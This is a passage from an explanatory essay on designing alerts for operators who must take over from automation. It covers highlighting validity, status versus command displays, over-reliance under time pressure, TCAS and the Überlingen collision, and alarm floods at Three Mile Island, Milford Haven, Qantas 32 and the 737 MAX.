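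The paper also suggests lack of training as a reason for the mistakes. A professional pilot might check the landing icon out of habit before choosing to land. However, the instructions had told participants to land immediately only if the icon showed that they could, and they had 17 seconds to read the icon and apply that rule. Under time pressure, people may almost ignore an icon that isn't highlighted, so highlighting some items may have some of the effect of suppressing the others.

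### When the highlight is wrong

According to the formula above, highlighting shortens the average search whenever it marks the target more often than chance would, which is more than 20 per cent of the time if two icons out of ten are marked. But Fisher and Tan reported that in experiments people could take longer to find a target with highlighting than without it, at least when the display offered few options. According to Johnson and colleagues, the pair's later work showed that the result depends on the type of highlighting, how often it marks the target (its validity), and how likely people are to look at the highlighted items first.

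The formula leaves out the time people spend deciding whether to trust a mark, and any difficulty in reading a marked item. These effects matter most on small displays. If one item out of five is marked and the mark is right half the time, the predicted saving is only the time it takes to check three-quarters of an item, so a brief hesitation could cancel it. Philipsen, in *Half valid colour highlighting and visual search in menu options*, describes earlier findings that when highlighting was right in half of the trials, some forms of it made searches worse, but colour did not. This favours a steady colour over other kinds of marking.

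A good layout reduces the need for highlighting. In *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance*, Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues tested realistic Space Shuttle screens, including redesigned versions, with correct highlighting, incorrect highlighting and none. Both the layout and whether the highlighting was correct affected search time, and correct highlighting helped people search the original, poorly laid-out screens.

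Incorrect marks can also lead people to the wrong answer. *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 56 people searched a room for one of 48 objects built from toy blocks, many of them deliberately similar. They wore a see-through headset display that could show an arrow pointing to the target, a small map with the target highlighted, or a picture of the target. The aids were always right for half of the participants and wrong in 17 per cent of trials for the other half. In those trials, the target was missing and the arrow or map indicated a similar object. The second group knew that the aids could be wrong and that they could answer "not present".

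People were right 89 per cent of the time with a correct arrow, 13 per cent with a wrong one, and about 65 per cent with no aid. Results with the map were almost the same. Accuracy fell less with the picture, from 80 per cent when it was correct to 43 per cent when it was wrong. (The paper also gives 57 per cent for the picture in one place, which appears to be the error rate.) The picture encouraged people to compare it with the object in front of them, while the arrow let them answer without checking carefully.

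Average accuracy can hide this problem. An arrow that is right five times out of six gives an overall accuracy of about 76 per cent, which is still better than searching without help. But almost every wrong arrow leads to an error, and in an emergency one error may be enough to lose the aircraft. Participants who rejected a wrong arrow took 41 seconds on average, while those who accepted it took 11. An operator with 10 seconds to act would not have time for the same checking. The figures for wrong aids are imprecise because each participant was given only two wrong aids of each type.

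### What people miss while following a pointer

A correct mark can also make an operator miss other objects, because it leaves less attention for them. Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, found that cues helped people detect expected targets but drew attention away from unexpected ones. The effect was smaller when the cues were only partly reliable. In a related experiment by Yeh and Wickens, *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), 16 military personnel piloted an unmanned aircraft and searched for camouflaged targets, with cues that were right either always or 75 per cent of the time.

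Warden and colleagues describe several studies by Yeh's group in which people overlooked uncued threats of higher priority while a headset cued something else. One study compared a headset arrow with a handheld display, using cues that were 85 per cent reliable. Soldiers did better with the arrow when it was right, but it caused more trouble when it was wrong. A review of many experiments found a similar drawback in aircraft head-up displays, which project information onto the pilot's forward view. Symbols that lined up with the outside world helped pilots but made them worse at detecting events the display did not show.

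Later evidence for this effect is weaker. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024) reports three experiments, on a desktop screen, in a headset and in virtual reality, in which people looked for a routine target and a less expected, high-priority one. In every experiment, they missed the high-priority target slightly more often when the system cued the routine one, but the difference was not significant even with the three experiments combined (*p* = 0.14). Plausible effects range from 1 percentage point fewer errors to 10 points more, so the data are compatible with either no harm or serious harm. High-priority targets appeared in only a few trials, which limited the experiments' ability to detect an effect.

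A highlighted wind icon could make the drone's operator miss a second aircraft entering the camera picture. The system should therefore keep checking for new dangers after it sends the request, and move the highlight if one becomes more urgent. This is better than making the highlight fainter, which would also make it less useful.

### Sound, speech and touch

Sound can attract an operator who is looking away from a yellow icon, and it works well together with a visual sign. In a driving study by Naujoks and colleagues, cited in a review by Gundappa and colleagues, drivers reacted faster and kept better to their lane when a tone was added to flashing icons. But a tone carries little detail, and another study in the review found that people had more difficulty interpreting sounds without a visual sign. Giving every kind of fault its own tone would require operators to remember rarely heard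 tones in an emergency.

Speech can name the problem, and listeners tend to look quickly at an object when a speaker mentions it. But an operator who needs the second fact has to wait for the first, and spoken words don't remain available to check and may clash with radio traffic. Icons stay on the screen, and the operator can look at them in any order, though still only one at a time. The drone experiment supports using both, since speech with highlights did better than highlights alone.

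Touch signals, such as a vibrating seat or control stick, can alert someone in a noisy room. They can indicate urgency or a direction, but they can hardly convey whether the problem is wind or a failing battery unless the operator has learned a code. According to the same review, drivers generally prefer signals that use more than one sense, but find them more annoying as senses are added, especially touch. Annoyance is a minor drawback in a real emergency, but if requests are frequent or often unnecessary, operators may turn the signals off or learn to ignore them.

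For most take-over requests, a reasonable combination is a tone to attract attention, highlighted icons that stay on the screen, and a short spoken message stating the same facts. Vibration is also useful where operators may not hear the tone. If one channel fails, the others still carry the alert.

### Labels on the camera view

Icons around the edge of a screen force the operator to look back and forth between the readings and the scene. According to the proximity compatibility principle, which Christopher Wickens and others developed, people combine two pieces of information more easily when they are close together. For a drone or ship, this suggests putting labels on the camera picture.

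In *Visual Search in Augmented Reality*, Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2022) tested the principle with 25 people who searched a room for one of 32 objects. The aids in this earlier experiment were always right.

| Aid in the headset | Average time to find the object |
|---|---|
| None | 10.2 s |
| Picture of the target | 9.2 s |
| Map with the target highlighted | 6.7 s |
| Arrow pointing at the target | 4.9 s |

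The arrow also reduced errors from 19 to 7 per cent. Showing people where to look saved much more time than reminding them what the object looked like. People were faster overall when the aids appeared in the centre of the view (6.5 seconds) than about 15 degrees lower (7.3 seconds), because they did not have to look down. Centring the map, which covered more of the scene than the arrow, did not make people faster. In Warden's later virtual-reality experiment, moving the map 20 degrees down improved performance by reducing clutter. Simple pointers therefore belong in the middle of the view and detailed maps at the edge.

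The object may also lie outside a narrow camera view. Warden found that people searched faster with two cues than with one. The first cue gave the general direction and the second marked the exact object. The benefit was largest in the headset, whose display covered only a small part of the wearer's surroundings. For a drone, an arrow at the edge of the picture could show the operator which way to turn the camera, and an outline could mark the obstacle once it came into view.

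Outlines can be useful even if the system doesn't know which object matters. *Cueing directs attention towards visual search items, rather than enhancing their processing* reports that, in displays of 24 items, people made fewer errors with the faintest targets when a yellow box surrounded every item. The boxes showed where the items were, but not which one was the target. Outlines around everything the drone's sensors have detected might similarly help an operator in fog. Wind has no outline, so the display would need a label or shading over the part of the sky where it is too strong.

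In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tried a related display with a small autonomous vessel in a harbour. A vision-language model, which interprets images and produces text, chose a cautious course from a set of possible paths or kept the vessel where it was. Operators ashore saw a wide camera view, a map and the model's explanation, and could take control with a joystick at any time. In the tests, the vessel met a buoy with a flag warning of divers.

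During five sessions, the operators described their thoughts aloud and answered questions afterwards. They had to divide their attention between the map and the camera picture, and asked for labels in the picture showing the hazard, its distance and its direction. They wanted short text instead of dense explanations, and a permanent, unmistakable sign of whether they or the software had control. They would also have liked to know when the system had last detected the hazard. One of the model's explanations was about 50 words long and would take roughly 12 seconds to read at four words per second. A label such as "Divers, 40 m, right" gives the most urgent part of it.

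Five sessions with one kind of hazard can suggest what to build but cannot show that labels improve decisions. The researchers triggered the alerts by hand, and the model needed about 30 seconds to answer, which is too slow for many take-over requests. In separate tests on 40 harbour scenes, models sometimes missed the diver flag or confused a distant person in the water with a buoy. If the software labels a swimmer "buoy", the results with wrong arrows suggest that many operators would believe it. A label should therefore leave the object visible, and where the software is unsure, "unknown object" is safer than a guess.

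### Checking that the operator has noticed

Highlighting makes the operator more likely to see an item but doesn't guarantee it. The system can check by tracking the operator's gaze. If the operator has not looked at the wind icon after two seconds, the system can make it flash or announce the wind aloud. Gaze tracking needs calibration, may confuse neighbouring icons, and cannot detect what the operator has heard. It is also better at showing that an operator has missed a reading than that they have understood it. Switching off a highlight after a single look, as Klößner and colleagues' software did with its simulated operator, would therefore be risky with a real person.

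The system can also ask for an acknowledgement, such as a key press. In the search for one of 32 objects, the headset drew a box around whatever object the wearer was looking at, and the wearer pressed a key to select it. Without an aid, people still selected the wrong object in about 19 per cent of trials. The box and the key press showed which object they had looked at and chosen, but not whether they had recognised it. In an emergency, people may also press the key just to silence an alarm.

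Read-back, in which the operator repeats the message, is common in aviation. Repeating "strong wind" shows that the operator heard the words. Stating the consequence, for example "too windy to climb", is better evidence of understanding but takes perhaps 2 seconds. In the original drone example, noticing, reading two items, deciding and acting take 8.5 seconds. Adding this read-back brings the total to 10.5 seconds, which fits a 13-second budget but not a 10-second one. Software would also need time to interpret the answer, unless a human colleague is listening.

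The system can check the operator's choice against its own readings. In the five emergencies with the damaged drone, it had a reading that ruled out an immediate landing. When a participant chose to land, it could have flashed the landing icon and prompted the participant to choose again. Participants took about 3 of their 7 seconds to decide, so most would have had some time left. The check delays the operator only when the choice conflicts with a reading. It would not catch an operator who picks a permitted action for the wrong reason, and if the landing icon were wrong, it would interrupt a correct decision.

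## Should the display describe the situation or propose an action?

An operator who spots the two highlighted icons immediately still has to work out what to do about them. In the drone example, this takes four seconds, twice as long as reading the icons. The designer could remove most of that step by replacing both icons with the word "Descend". A status display shows the wind and altitude and leaves the operator to choose an action, while a command display shows "Descend".

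The drone's figures allow a rough estimate of the time saved. A command is one item to read, and a trained operator should take about as long to accept it as to make a rehearsed choice.

| Display | Notice | Read | Decide | Act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Descend" | 1.5 s | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s | 4.5 s |
| Wind and altitude | 1.5 s | 2 s | 4 s | 1 s | 8.5 s |

If only five seconds are available, an operator with the status display will be too late.

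But a command can be wrong, and a command alone gives the operator nothing to check it against. Suppose a power line below the drone is missing from the software's map. An operator who is thinking about wind and height may look at the camera picture before descending and see the line, while one who reads "Descend" may press the key before looking. Knowing the reason also helps after the first move, because an operator who is descending to escape the wind can stop once the wind drops.

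A command display makes sense mainly when the software can identify an action that is probably right but lacks the authority, controls or certainty to take it.

Some displays fall between describing the situation and proposing an action. Slides hosted by NASA give the example of a cockpit traffic display, which can show all nearby aircraft, show only the most likely threat, offer possible actions or order "climb climb!!" A diagnosis such as "ice on the tail" is still status information, because it leaves the choice to the pilot, but it is also the software's inference and may be wrong.

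A designer can also shorten a status display without turning it into a command. Scali and Macredie argue in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency* that under time pressure a system can only compress or omit information, since people cannot process it any faster. In their example, a navigation program normally gives a driver the exact position of every waypoint. When there are too many, it shows a map of where waypoints are dense and the exact position of only the next one. The drone's display could replace wind and altitude with "Air too rough above". Scali and Macredie had not tested the idea, and they note that operators would first have to practise with both levels of detail.

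### Pilots who received right and wrong advice

Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tailplane can both cause a stall, a sudden loss of lift, but the remedies are nearly opposite. A pilot usually recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tailplane stall by raising the nose and retracting the flaps. The crew often cannot see the tail, so software that correctly locates the ice could help them a great deal.

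Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, used this problem to compare the two kinds of display. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a motion simulator, eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display showing the appropriate response. The aid was right 70 per cent of the time. Sarter and Schroeder also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice began to form and whether the pilot used the autopilot.

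Correct information from either display helped the pilots handle the ice. Incorrect information made both groups do worse than the pilots without an aid. The harm was especially large with the command display, and also in unfamiliar icing conditions. A chart from the same research project gives the frequency of stalls:

| Information | Frequency of stalls |
|---|---|
| No aid | 30% |
| Correct | 18% |
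| Incorrect | 89% |

These figures allow a rough calculation of how reliable such an aid has to be. If it is right with probability *r*, the expected frequency of stalls is

18*r* + 89(1 − *r*)

per cent. At 70 per cent reliability this comes to 39 per cent, so pilots would stall more often with the aid than without it. The aid breaks even when it is right about 83 per cent of the time. The chart does not separate status from command displays, and its highest figure equals eight in nine, so it may come from only a few approaches. Pilots might also check a more reliable aid less carefully, which would raise the break-even point.

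Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. They made an exception for emergencies such as a stall, where an immediate response may be worth the risk of a wrong one. The study is particularly relevant to take-over requests because the participants were professional pilots under time pressure. The result for unfamiliar conditions also matters because a machine is likely to issue such requests in those conditions.

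Other experiments point the same way, though less consistently. Researchers combined 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation, where a higher degree means that the machine does more of the analysis, decision or action. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (a rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) and with worse performance when it failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). The harm was most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions, which is roughly the boundary between status and command displays. However, some of the experiments found no such trade-off.

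### Showing how far to trust the advice

Pilots who know that an aid is right 70 per cent of the time still don't know whether it is right in a given case. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a remedy with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 simulated approaches with an icing aid. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the others also saw a continually updated estimate of the aid's confidence in its own performance.

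The pilots with the updated estimate had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, which suggests that they treated the advice as something to test. Testing advice this way works only if the action is reversible and its effect shows in time. A drone operator can climb again if descending makes the drone less steady, but cannot restart the motors in time after cutting them.

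A designer could save operators some reading time by using the form of the message to convey the confidence estimate. For example, the display could give an order only when confidence is above a tested level, and otherwise show just the wind and altitude. Operators would need to learn in training what it means when no order appears.

### A command display in routine use

Airliners carry a command display called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It works independently of air traffic control by exchanging signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft. The simpler version, TCAS I, gives only proximity warnings, according to *AIM Decoded*, Angle of Attack's guide to the US flight information manual. TCAS II adds orders to climb, descend or otherwise change vertical speed.

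The pilots first see the other aircraft as a symbol on a traffic display. If it comes too close, the symbol changes colour and a voice announces "Traffic, traffic". This traffic advisory gives status information meant to help the crew find the other aircraft and prepare. If the danger continues, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb", and marks the vertical speeds to fly and to avoid.

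The system measures urgency mainly by time, roughly the distance to the other aircraft divided by the closing speed. Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots will meet in 40 seconds. Depending on altitude, the traffic advisory comes about 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, and the resolution advisory about 15 to 35 seconds before it. Pilots should begin the first manoeuvre within about 5 seconds, and respond within about 2.5 seconds if the resolution advisory becomes stronger or reverses.

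Slides from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describe how TCAS chooses between a climb and a descent. It predicts how much vertical distance each would put between the aircraft and compares this with a target that ranges from 300 to 700 feet depending on the situation. If only a descent would reach the target, TCAS orders a descent. If both would, it chooses the one that doesn't take the aircraft through the other's altitude. If the two aircraft will pass far enough apart horizontally, it gives no order.

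The pilots receive an order instead of a problem to solve because checking the situation would leave less time to climb. Suppose the order to climb comes 25 seconds before the closest approach and the aircraft climbs at 25 feet per second. If we ignore the time the aircraft takes to reach that rate, a pilot who responds after 5 seconds gains 500 feet. Spending another 8 seconds checking the situation first would reduce that to 300 feet.

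The wording of a command also matters. One TCAS command used to be "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust", and pilots had to check their instruments to find out which way to adjust it. Version 7.1 replaced it with "Level-Off, Level-Off" to make it clearer that the pilot must climb or descend less steeply, according to an FAA booklet.

Commands may not work as well for a drone with no safe plan as they do in TCAS. TCAS solves one narrow problem with few possible answers, and engineers have tested its rules against many encounters. Airbus has built autopilots that can fly the commanded manoeuvre themselves. By contrast, a take-over request often means the software has reached the limits of its rules.

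### When two sources give contrary orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had TCAS. The controller, handling two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late.

| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 s | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
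| 43 s | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 s | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 s | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 0 s | The aircraft collide |

The Boeing crew followed TCAS. In the Tupolev, the co-pilot said the system was ordering a climb, but the captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

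If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. The controller's plan might also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. But the controller did not know what TCAS had ordered, and the Tupolev's manuals were unclear about which source had priority. The Tupolev's crew therefore had to decide which source to trust as well as what to do, with about half a minute left.

The International Civil Aviation Organization responded in 2003 with a clearer rule. Pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, and must never manoeuvre against it. Once the crew reports the advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports the conflict is over. The rule relies on the two TCAS units coordinating to choose opposite directions, so a pilot who disobeys an advisory may fly towards an aircraft whose pilot is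 following one.

The rule also changes who is responsible. According to FAA guidance quoted by Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond to an advisory effectively takes over responsibility for safe separation. When a crew does manoeuvre in response to an advisory, controllers in the United States are not responsible for standard separation until the aircraft returns to its assigned altitude and course, the controller issues new instructions, or the crew reports that the manoeuvre is complete, according to Angle of Attack.

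Engineers also changed the TCAS software, and version 7.1 is better at reversing an order when two aircraft are both climbing or both descending, as the Tupolev and the Boeing were.

A drone operator could face the same conflict if the drone's display shows an instruction to descend while an air traffic controller asks for a climb. Designers need to decide which instruction takes priority before the system enters service, and operators need to practise following that rule. A status display wouldn't give a contrary instruction, but it doesn't resolve the conflict. If the Tupolev crew had seen only the other aircraft's position, they would probably have followed the controller anyway.

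### Advice that people have no time to check

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong. Complacency is a related failure to monitor automation closely enough. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that complacency occurs when other manual tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do when an operator has to fly the drone and talk on the radio while judging a recommendation.

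Explaining the advice should make it easier to check. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, using a task where participants assigned uninhabited vehicles to missions. For each mission, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the vehicle recommended by an automated aid, which gave either less or more information about its reasoning.

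With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. More explanation improved accuracy and increased trust, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure. To illustrate with invented figures, explanation might raise accuracy from 80 to 88 per cent with 25 seconds and from 70 to 78 per cent with 12. Accuracy rises by 8 points in both cases, but it is still 10 points lower with the shorter time. Designers should therefore not use better explanations to justify giving operators less time. Many take-over requests allow less than 12 seconds, and the benefit of explanation might disappear at 5 seconds, when people can hardly read it.

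It may also matter whether people see the advice before or after they have formed their own opinion. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave members of the public logic puzzles in which they chose a medicine for a sick alien from its symptoms and a set of rules. Each person worked under one of four conditions:

- no advice
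- a recommendation with an explanation, shown at the start
- the same advice, shown only after the person had made an initial decision
- a random mixture of the other three

In the first experiment, 159 people worked in four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without timers. The timers changed people's behaviour when they first worked with them, but that behaviour stayed much the same after the timers were removed. For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues therefore assigned 316 people to work for 20 minutes either with or without time pressure throughout.

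Under time pressure, people who saw the advice at the start were faster than those in the other conditions but also over-relied on it more. This pattern did not appear without time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues regard a recommendation as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust their judgement, and suggest that people in a hurry stop adjusting too soon.

People who over-relied on the AI in the first half of a session tended to do so again in the second half. In the mixed condition, people who seldom over-relied did better than both the AI alone and people without advice, but those who often over-relied did not. Simulator records could show which operators tend to over-rely, and trainers could then give them more practice with wrong advice.

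Asking the operator to decide before seeing the system's advice adds time. In the drone example, noticing, reading two items and deciding take 7.5 seconds. Reading the advice, comparing it with the decision and acting might take another 3. The total of 10.5 seconds fits the 13-second budget but would not fit a 10-second one. A quicker version would show the advice only when it differs from the operator's choice.

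Deciding before seeing an AI's answer does not remove the effect of time pressure either. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was wrong on half of the 24 reviews. In one condition, participants earned a bonus only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds.

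This time limit made people worse at using correct advice to fix a mistake and at rejecting wrong advice. The effect was significant when a language model explained the answer, although people with these explanations were more accurate overall than those without them. They took only about 20 seconds per review under the limit, so part of the harm came from hurrying more than necessary. A visible countdown on a take-over display might have a similar effect. However, neither the online workers nor the puzzle solvers were trained operators, and a mistake could cost them little more than a bonus.

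More recent work has not settled how professionals behave. No participant in the 2026 studies by Giacchetta and colleagues faced a take-over deadline. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* that people need to adjust their trust when a system's performance changes or other sources contradict it. An operator can hardly do that for the first time during an emergency, so training has to include failures of the aid.

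### Offering two or three options

Instead of one order, the display can offer a short list of actions with the main drawback of each:

- Climb: stronger wind above
- Descend and fly round: lands with 12% battery

Participants in the drone experiment by Gundappa and colleagues asked for hints about what to do. A list of actions with their drawbacks could have helped in the five emergencies where many of them chose an impossible landing. The list also contains status information. It shows the decisive fact, the wind, as a drawback next to climbing, which the wind rules out. An operator who disagrees with the software can therefore see at least part of the reason for its assessment.

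The extra reading takes up much of the time the operator saves on thinking. Each option and its drawback count as two items to read, and choosing between prepared options might take 2 seconds.

| Display | Items | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| One command | 1 | 4.5 s |
| One command with a reason | 2 | 5.5 s |
| Wind and altitude | 2 | 8.5 s |
| Two options with drawbacks | 4 | 8.5 s |
| Three options with drawbacks | 6 | 10.5 s |

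On these assumptions, two options take as long as the simple status display. A third option adds 2 seconds, almost all of it for reading, because choice time rises only slightly with the number of options. It also brings the total to six items, more than the three or four an operator can safely hold in mind. Two options are therefore a sensible limit when the operator has about ten seconds.

The experimental evidence is less favourable than the argument. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared different ways of dividing a control task between people and software. Performance was significantly worse when people and the system generated options jointly than when either did so alone, possibly because people spent time comparing their own ideas with the machine's. The result may not apply to the drone's list, which would be shorter and include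 drawbacks, but it is a reason to test such lists before using them.

A list of actions can also leave out the best one, such as stopping to hover, and an operator under pressure may never think of it. Operators may give the first option too much weight. Designers can reduce these risks by giving each kind of action a fixed place on the screen and by adding "Other actions possible" when the software has not checked every action. Neither measure helps if the drawbacks shown are wrong.

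### When each form does better

The choice between status and command depends on how often the operator ends up taking the right action with each display, how quickly, and what a mistake costs. Let *r* be the probability of the right action with a command and *q* the probability with a status display. If *L* is the loss per second of delay, *s* the number of seconds that the command saves and *D* the difference in value between the right action and the wrong one, the command does better when

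*r* > *q* − *L* × *s* / *D*

In the drone example, each second of delay loses 5 points, the command saves 4 seconds, and the right action is worth 68 points more than the wrong one (*D*). The last term is then 20 / 68, or about 0.29. If operators with the status display are right 90 per cent of the time, the command does better as long as it leads to the right action more than 61 per cent of the time. But if the wrong action could kill someone and *D* is 500 points, the command has to lead to the right action more than 86 per cent of the time.

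Which display is better depends on how long the operator has to act. If the operator has 10 seconds and loses nothing by using them, the better display is the one more likely to lead to the right action. With only 6 seconds, the status display is too slow, so the command is better unless a wrong action would do more harm than no action.

The value of *r* must come from situations where the operator has to step in. Software that chooses well during 99 per cent of a flight might choose well in only 60 per cent of take-overs, because take-overs happen in the situations it handles worst. When its sensors disagree, it has little basis for a command, and the operator needs the readings. If it has checked a known manoeuvre but needs approval to carry it out, a command with a short reason is more suitable. Options are most useful when the software can predict the consequences but a person has to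 weigh them, as when a failing drone can come down in either a lake or a car park.

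## When does leaving information out do more harm than overload?

A list of two options leaves most of the drone's readings off the screen, and any of the missing readings could have changed the decision. But showing every reading would delay or confuse the operator.

When an autonomous system has no safe plan, it often scores the importance of its readings incorrectly, so some decisive readings score no higher than irrelevant ones. If a designer raises the display threshold to reduce overload, the screen also loses some decisive readings, and lowering the threshold to recover them brings back irrelevant ones.

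In this invented example, the system ranks 20 readings, only one of which is decisive. The decision fails if the system hides that reading or if the operator sees it but finishes too late.

| Readings shown | Decisive one hidden | Too late, short time budget | Failure, short time budget | Too late, long time budget | Failure, long time budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 4% | 33% | 0% | 30% |
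| 4 | 15% | 12% | 25% | 2% | 17% |
| 8 | 5% | 35% | 38% | 5% | 10% |
| 20 | 0% | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

Four readings work best with the short time budget and eight with the long one. With more time, extra readings do less harm, so omission becomes the greater risk. A better ranking of the readings would reduce both omission and overload, but it requires better sensors or a better model of the situation.

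### Three emergencies with too many messages

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The firm that designed the plant had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never solved the problem. A shift supervisor told the Commission that at least 52 alarms were lit even on ordinary days.

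The two operators on duty at Three Mile Island began with the steps they had learned for a turbine and reactor shutdown. One of them, Craig Faust, later told the President's Commission that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The operators then relied on a familiar reading, the water level in one tank, and concluded that the system was filling up. They cut the emergency water supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, which left much of the core uncovered for long periods. The alarm printer ran more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. The Commission thought the control room might be adequate for normal operation but called it seriously deficient in an accident.

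An explosion hit the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994, about five hours after a lightning storm disrupted the plant. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The plant's designers had given 87 per cent of its alarms high priority, so the ranking hardly helped. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the number of alarms made the operators respond less effectively, and the control panel graphics gave no overview of the process. The staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

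On 4 November 2010, an engine burst on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 climbing out of Singapore. *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau, 2013) describes debris damage to the structure and many systems. The aircraft's central display, which lists faults with the procedure for each, first showed an engine overheat, then filled with other messages. David Evans, a check captain on board, later said there were 43 messages in the first minute and about ten more after that. A fire warning appeared for only a second or two before the display returned to the overheat message and restarted a 30-second wait.

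The aircraft was still controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew decided to fly a holding pattern. ATSB reports that they told air traffic control they needed about 30 minutes to work through the messages. It took them about 50, with five pilots in the cockpit instead of the usual two or three. They also judged the instructions before following them, and refused to move fuel between tanks because they did not trust the damaged fuel system. They landed safely. Airplane Geeks Podcast's *QF32 A380 Uncontained Engine Failure* summarizes the captain's account, in which the crew worked through a hundred checklists in two hours, but that probably covers more of the flight.

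| Emergency | Messages | Period | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | More than 100 | First few minutes | Followed the shutdown routine, then cut the cooling water |
| Milford Haven | 275 | Last 11 minutes | Tried to keep the unit running |
| Qantas 32 | About 43 | First minute | Gained time and worked through the list |

The Qantas crew received messages at the highest rate of the three but had the best outcome, largely because it had more time and more people available. A drone operator with 13 seconds to act has neither advantage and would be closer to the position of the refinery operators.

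### What the same control rooms left out

At Three Mile Island, a light indicated that the relief valve was closed. It showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close the valve, whether or not the valve had moved. The operators trusted the light and did not act on other signs of a leak, so water escaped for more than two hours. Some key indicators were on the back of the panel, and several instruments went off their scales. Reducing the display from 100 alarms to three would still have left the operators misled if that light had been one of the three.

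The refinery had the same defect, with its control system indicating that a control valve was open when it was shut. At both plants, the missing fact also made the overload worse, because dozens of alarms looked like separate problems when a single stuck valve would have explained them.

Information can be missing from training as well as from the screen. In September 1977 a valve of the same kind stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators there also wrongly reduced the emergency water. The reactor was at only 9 per cent power, and they isolated the valve after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the regulator both investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do.

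In the best-known recent case, Boeing added software to the 737 MAX and asked to leave it out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The software, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the airflow. It used one sensor at a time.

On 29 October 2018, that sensor gave false readings on Lion Air flight 610. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that was not happening, and the instruments showed that speed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The captain countered it each time until he handed control to the first officer, who countered it less strongly. The aircraft crashed into the sea about 11 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

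Another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They cut the electric power to the tail trim and reached their destination. Their maintenance entry did not mention that the control column had shaken or that they had cut the trim power, so the next crew did not learn of the remedy. An alert that the two angle sensors disagreed would have pointed to the cause, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft whose airlines had bought an optional indicator.

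In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to unwanted trim without simulating the other alerts that a failed sensor sets off. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond quickly therefore didn't account for those alerts. The Lion Air crew received too many alerts about the consequences of the failure, but none that identified the cause. The NTSB asked for tools that would direct pilots to the most urgent action when several alerts come at once.

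After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA described the symptoms of the malfunction and the cut-out switches to airlines. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 used those switches on 10 March 2019, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They restored electric power to the trim, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. The information from Boeing and the FAA was correct but did not make clear how soon the crew had to act or that they had to control their speed.

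### Both errors on one drone display

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) examined how much a display should explain when several drones act by themselves. Its display showed a map of four drones searching for people and a video stream from each. When a drone changed its behaviour, the display explained why, for example that it was flying lower and slower because of mist.

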